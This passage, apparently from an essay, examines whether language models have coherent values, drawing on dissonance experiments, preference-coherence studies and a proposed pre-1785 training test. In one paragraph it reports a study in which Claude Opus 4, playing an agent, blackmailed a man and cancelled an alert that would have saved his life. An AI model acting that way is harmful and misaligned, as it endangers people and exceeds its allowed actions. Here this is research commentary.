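The closest thing to a dissonance experiment on a language model copies the essay experiments that psychologists ran on students. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each one, they told it to disregard the essay and answer four questions about Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. Its ratings of Putin were about one standard deviation higher after favourable essays than after statistics essays, and about one standard deviation lower after critical essays.

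This could happen without anything like dissonance, because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a page of praise makes more praise likely. So in a second study, with 900 essays, Lehr and colleagues also varied the instructions. In some cases they ordered the model to write a particular essay, and in others they told it that it could choose freely, though one kind of essay would be more useful to them. According to the classic theory, only a free choice should create much dissonance.

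Favourable essays raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations, compared with essays on statistics, when the model was ordered to write them and by 1.24 when it had a nominal choice. Critical essays lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. About three-quarters of the shift therefore occurred without any choice, and the offer of a choice accounted for the rest. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5, didn't explain the extra shift.

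Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had a functional analogue of human selfhood, though they allowed that its mechanism might not resemble ours. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues (2025) objected that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers, and that explaining this doesn't require supposing a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) denied that they had treated the model as sentient. They had claimed only that it mimics dissonance, and they offered new data against the critics' explanation.

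The results show at most that GPT-4o mimics people, and it is unclear whether it mimics how they actually behave or how textbooks describe them. In the replication across 39 laboratories, reminding students that they were free to refuse made almost no difference to their opinions. GPT-4o behaved more like the students described in psychology textbooks. Its training data presumably included many descriptions of the textbook result, and it may have reproduced that pattern.

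If GPT-4o already had a low opinion of Putin, writing an essay criticizing him gave it no conflict to resolve. Yet its ratings of him still fell, and they fell further when it had a choice.

Lehr and colleagues found that the model's stated opinion moved to fit something it had just written. This kind of change is less relevant to the question about values. They didn't show the model two of its own moral judgments and ask whether it could hold both.

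### Consistent answers and inconsistent conduct

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for coherence more directly, by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had more coherent preferences, with fewer circles like the one in the money pump. A model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise questions about A, B and C form a circle.

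Critics replied that such measurements are unstable, since a model's answers can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If researchers ask it to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A, its preferences will seem circular. If they list A before C in the last question, its preferences will seem coherent. Researchers can correct for this by asking every question in both orders, but they can't anticipate every such quirk.

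If larger models really are more coherent, it may be because they learned more accurately from the writing of people whose preferences are already mostly coherent, not because any of them noticed a conflict and resolved it.

A model's actions can also be less consistent than its answers. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an AI agent in a fictional company, with the goal of serving American interests. To protect that goal, it blackmailed a man over an affair in 4 per cent of trials where it could, and cancelled an alert that would have saved his life in 58 per cent. Yet it never let him die merely to save itself. Almost nobody thinks blackmail is worse than killing, so these choices are hard to fit into one sensible ranking. Cancelling an alert may have seemed more passive than writing a threat, much as pulling a lever seems better to most people than pushing a man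 off a bridge. If so, the model has an inconsistency that people share, and it apparently did nothing to resolve it.

To resolve a conflict as Sable does, a system has to detect its own tendencies and then change them. There is some evidence for the first ability. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models trained to make risky decisions could afterwards describe themselves as risk-taking, although the training examples never mentioned risk-taking. But Ward knew of no study that had tested whether an AI system can examine its own goals and change them as a result. Ward considers this possibility a neglected point about AI risk, because people usually assume that an AI agent's goals are fixed.

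A conversation doesn't ordinarily change the model, so any conclusion the model reaches in one conversation is lost by the next. The model would be more like Bentham if it could carry a conclusion forward and build on it for thirty years.

### Talking a model out of its values

Models revise what they say about their values when somebody argues with them. Au and Noronha (2025) found that models gave way under philosophical pressure aimed at their identity and their reasons for holding their values. In an informal test from 2026, a long prompt led ChatGPT 5.5 through a version of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" adapted to a model's own situation. In all 20 fresh conversations, it accepted the conclusion that there was an active point of view from which it was considering the question. The prompt's author had written it to answer every objection that earlier models had raised, so the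 result is better evidence that the prompt was persuasive than that the model reflected independently.

In these cases, as in the ethics classes on meat, the argument comes from a person. A model that abandons a value after a user's argument might be responding to the argument or to the user's evident wish to persuade it. Researchers could test which by having the user present the same argument while saying she hopes the model will reject it.

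Anthropic has asked its models what they think of their own training. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered, "I'm using spec-shaped values to judge the spec." The "spec" is the constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The model added that its endorsement was worthless if any model trained on such a document would endorse it. This reasoning is sound. A child raised in the Westboro Baptist Church would also have endorsed the church's teachings, because she would have judged them by the standards it taught her. Megan Phelps-Roper left the church partly because people showed her that its teachings conflicted with one another, and a model could check its own values for conflicts in the same way.

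In the 2026 constitution, Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection, but doesn't treat such agreement as strong evidence that the values are right, because training produced it. Anthropic also wants to know where Claude disagrees. Under the constitution, Claude may reach novel and controversial conclusions when it thinks about ethics, but should act conventionally by default and suspect its own reasoning if that reasoning leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share.

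Bentham roughly followed that rule on homosexuality, since he accepted where his argument led but did not publish the essay. The rule is sensible for a system whose mistakes could spread through millions of conversations, and it would have stopped a model from acting on Bentham's argument for torture. But it would also have treated Benjamin Lay's opposition to slavery in 1738 as a possible sign of faulty reasoning, because most people around him accepted slavery, though a model in his position could at least tell Anthropic that it disagreed.

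### A model that has read nothing since 1785

When a current model objects to factory farming, it may simply be repeating Singer or Bentham. Developers could test whether a model can go beyond its sources, as Bentham may have done, by training one only on texts that predate his work.

The right cut-off date depends on the conclusion being tested. For animals it would have to be before Primatt's book of 1776. For homosexuality it could be 1785, and the training text would be unlikely to include Bentham's essay, which he never published. The developers would still have to search the text for modern introductions and footnotes. They would also have to train the model to answer questions without using examples written by modern people, or it might pick up modern attitudes. And there is far less text from before 1785 than current models are trained on, so the model might fail simply because it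 couldn't follow a long argument.

Asking an AI system directly whether the law should punish sodomy would be a poor test, because the question suggests that the answer might be no. Researchers could instead give it Bentham's task of going through every offence in a penal code and stating whom each one harms. They could then see whether it remarks, without prompting, that one of the offences has no victim.

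Researchers would have to run the test many times and count how often the model defended sodomy. If it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any essay, whatever its instructions, then 1,000 essays would include at least one defence about 63 per cent of the time. A single brilliant essay would therefore be weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if the model defended sodomy often when its instructions included the principle of utility, and hardly ever when they didn't.

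The researchers could also vary the audience by telling the model that its reader is a bishop in half the runs and Helvétius in the other half. If the model's conclusions changed with the principle but not with the reader, the model would be reasoning from a value to a verdict that its sources condemned, without relying on anyone's expected approval. This wouldn't show whether the conflict bothered the model. One sign that it did would be if the model returned to the subject without being asked, after noting that the offence had no victim and moving on to forgery.
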